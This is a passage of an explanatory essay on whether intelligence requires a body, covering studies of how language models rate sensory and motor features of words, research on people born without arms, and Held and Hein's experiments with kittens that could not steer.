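Two of the four models, GPT-4 and Gemini, had trained on images as well as text. If seeing helps a model understand words, these two should have improved most on features related to sight. Xu and colleagues measured how closely each feature was related to sight by correlating people's ratings for it with their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a word is to picture and close to zero for taste and torso movements.

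The closer a feature was to sight, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. That relationship accounted for about 70% of the differences in improvement across the 18 features. For Gemini's improvement on PaLM 2, it accounted for about 26%.

GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about either to isolate the effect of the images. But a model that was better all round should have improved as much on taste as on vision, so the larger gain on vision is some evidence that images made the difference. GPT-4 also improved on touch, although neither model had any touch data. This makes sense because a picture of a wool jumper contains many clues about how it feels. People make similar inferences. Xu and colleagues cite research that found that people born with little or no sight understand colour words much as sighted people do.

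These models are old; Xu and colleagues collected the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in mid-2023. They later tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, which did about as well as GPT-4 and had the same weakness on senses and movement. Other researchers have had models produce words freely instead of rating them. No model's answers correlated with people's above 0.37, while people's answers correlated with each other's above 0.9. The models came closer to people when asked to rate words, and larger models came closer than smaller ones. Models therefore seem to contain more knowledge of bodily experience than they use unless asked about it.

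Even a perfect score on these ratings would show only that a model could describe bodies as people do. Judging that people pick up mugs with their hands is a different skill from working out where the fingers should go. GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model than GPT-4, usually failed to put a simulated mug in the right place. A low score would not show that a model reasons badly, either, since a person could misjudge how much the torso contributes to the meaning of *flower* and still reason very well about subjects such as law.

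A body might help a mind learn from less material, even if it isn't necessary for learning. Xu and colleagues note that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, trained on as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. Fellous and colleagues make a similar comparison with infants, who learn language from far less material while moving, touching things and dealing with other people. But infants also start with brains that evolved to learn language, so their bodies can't account for the whole difference.

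### People born without arms

Researchers can test a narrower claim about bodies by studying people who have had limited movement since birth. When someone watches another person wave, the watcher's brain activates some of its own plans for waving. According to one influential theory, this silent imitation, called motor simulation, is how people understand what others are doing. Someone born without arms has never waved, and their brain seems to have no area for controlling the missing arms, because neighbouring body parts use that space instead. If the theory is right, they should find it harder to recognise a wave.

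Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people born with missing or severely shortened arms. They watched progressively longer clips of an actress miming actions, such as playing the guitar, until they could name each one. All five did as well as people with typical arms.

The five participants then watched videos that showed an actor only as a few dots of light marking the main joints. Compared with other people, three of them recognised fewer arm actions than leg actions, but the other two did slightly better on arm actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded from those two that vision alone is enough to recognise actions, even when the picture is extremely poor.

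Vannuscorps and Caramazza later withdrew part of that conclusion. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they added three people to the original five and compared all eight with the original group of 27 people with typical limbs.

| Test | Born with missing or shortened arms | Typical limbs |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length needed to recognise a mimed action (step out of 14, median) | 4.3 | 4.7 |
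| Arm actions recognised from dots, out of 20 (median) | 10 | 14 |
| Leg actions recognised from dots, out of 20 (median) | 18 | 17 |
| The same arm actions in ordinary video, out of 20 (mean) | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The figures for the dots leave out a woman born with severely shortened arms and no legs. She recognised fewer actions of both kinds than the comparison group.

In ordinary video, both groups typically needed less than a second to recognise an action, so people can understand what others do with their arms without moving arms of their own. Being able to move one's own arms does seem to help when the picture is poor. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that silently copying a movement keeps it in mind for longer, giving the viewer more time to identify it. People born without arms are also worse at remembering a hand position for a few seconds, which fits this explanation.

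*Visual adaptation dominates bimodal visual-motor action adaptation* reports that earlier research found that people with severely shortened arms memorise arm actions normally. This could be consistent with a different result for arbitrary finger positions, because a person can remember "playing the guitar" as words, but an arbitrary finger position has no name.

The eight people still had a lot of physical experience. Four had at least one hand or some fingers, and one had fully working hands close to her shoulders. Seven had spent at least two years in higher education. Research volunteers aren't a random sample, but their education is more relevant to general intelligence than recognising a mimed guitar. Lacking normal arms didn't prevent them from developing intellectual abilities.

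Studies of other abilities have had similar results. In one common test, people see a drawing of a hand turned at some angle and say whether it is a left or a right hand. They take longer when the hand is in a position that would be awkward for their own. Psychologists took this as a sign that people solve the problem by imagining moving their own hand. But *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* reports that a man born without arms was as fast and accurate as other people, and that awkward positions slowed him down too. He had never had hands, so he couldn't have been using a memory of moving them.

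*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* found that some people born with facial paralysis recognise expressions as efficiently as anyone else. The paper argues that even one such case shows it is possible to recognise expressions efficiently without imitating them. It also acknowledges that these people might have developed unusually good vision to make up for their paralysis. If so, most people may still rely on imitation, even though a brain can learn to do without it.

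*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* sets out the reasoning behind such tests. If an ability depends on experience of a movement, people without that experience should do measurably worse. If they perform normally, that is evidence against the dependence, but only for that task. For example, if a person born without arms can recognise guitar playing, that tells us little about whether someone who had never moved could learn arithmetic.

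### Losing movement later in life

If the constitutive claim is right, losing control of the body should damage thought even in someone who grew up with normal movement. Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe a patient, J.R., whose brain areas for controlling movement deteriorated over three years. J.R. found it increasingly hard to carry out actions, but could still recognise them as quickly and accurately as other people.

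Other patients with damage to these areas do have trouble recognising actions. Their injuries usually extend beyond the areas that control movement, and many also have problems with attention or judging space, which could explain the difficulty. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that damage to the motor cortex makes it harder to process words for actions, which supports the constitutive claim.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the brain's control of movement helps with some thinking about movement, but that people can often do this thinking without it. It doesn't suggest that a person who can no longer move becomes less intelligent in general.

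### Kittens that could not steer

Experiments on animals can restrict movement more severely. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked freely, and its movements pulled the other along. The two therefore saw much the same things, but only the first controlled where it went.

Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a test in which one side appears to drop away. The kittens that had walked avoided the apparent drop, while those that had been carried showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that animals have to move themselves to learn to guide their movements by sight.

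This result suggests a possible weakness of video as training data. The passenger kittens saw roughly the same things as the walking ones, but their own actions didn't change what they saw. A policy trained only on video is in a similar position, because it didn't produce the movements in its training data.

In a 1970 follow-up, Hein and colleagues let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while being carried. The kittens passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking but failed it with the other, which rules out simpler explanations such as general weakness or fear of moving. In another experiment, having been carried made kittens slower to learn, once they were allowed to walk, to stretch out a leg towards an approaching surface.

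The kittens' learning was also quite specific. Those that could move around without ever seeing their own paws learned to walk by sight, but they couldn't reach accurately. A robot that has learned to cross a kitchen may likewise need separate practice at picking up a cup.

Later experiments cast doubt on whether kittens need to walk to learn to perceive depth. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues let some passenger kittens watch toy cars race around a track. Others could start a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. The kittens that paid more attention learned to tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow one, even though they hadn't walked in the light. Kittens that had spent a similar amount of time in the light with nothing interesting to do didn't learn this, so the original passengers may have failed because they were bored.

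Experiments on adults have been similarly inconsistent. Held and Hein had people look at their own hands through a prism that shifted everything to one side. People learned to correct for the shift when they moved their hands themselves, but not when an experimenter moved their hands for them. In a related experiment, people adjusted to a shifted view by walking around but not by riding in a wheelchair, even one they controlled themselves. Other laboratories later found that people could adapt when someone else moved them, and in some cases without any movement. Moving oneself often helps, perhaps because it makes the shift obvious, but it doesn't always seem necessary.

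If control over what one sees matters, very crude control can be enough. The kittens with the go-cart had a single switch, which is much simpler than any robot hand. The experiment is therefore poor support for the view that AI needs advanced hardware, even if AI does need to interact with the world. Also, the skills the passengers failed to learn were physical, such as avoiding a drop. Nobody tested whether the passengers were worse at solving problems unrelated to movement.

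### How much interaction was left

All of these people and animals had some physical interaction with the world. Someone born without arms still feels the floor, turns to look at things, eats, speaks and deals with other people. Other parts of the body can also make up for a missing one. For example, a person can learn that doors swing by pushing one with a shoulder or a foot.

Even the passenger kittens had eyes, ears, balance and touch, and brains that evolution had shaped over millions of years of moving around. Some of what an animal might learn through its body could already be built into such a brain, so a kitten or a child may need only a little interaction to bring it out. An AI model starts without that inheritance and might need more interaction to reach the same point, though it can read what people have learned.

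The human cases therefore count against the idea that intelligence needs normal movement or a complete human body. They can't show whether a person could become intelligent with no interaction at all, because no one has grown up that way. AI models come closest, and they have become expert in many fields without moving anything. But they learned from people who could move, so they don't show whether a model could become expert without ever receiving anything from a creature with a body.
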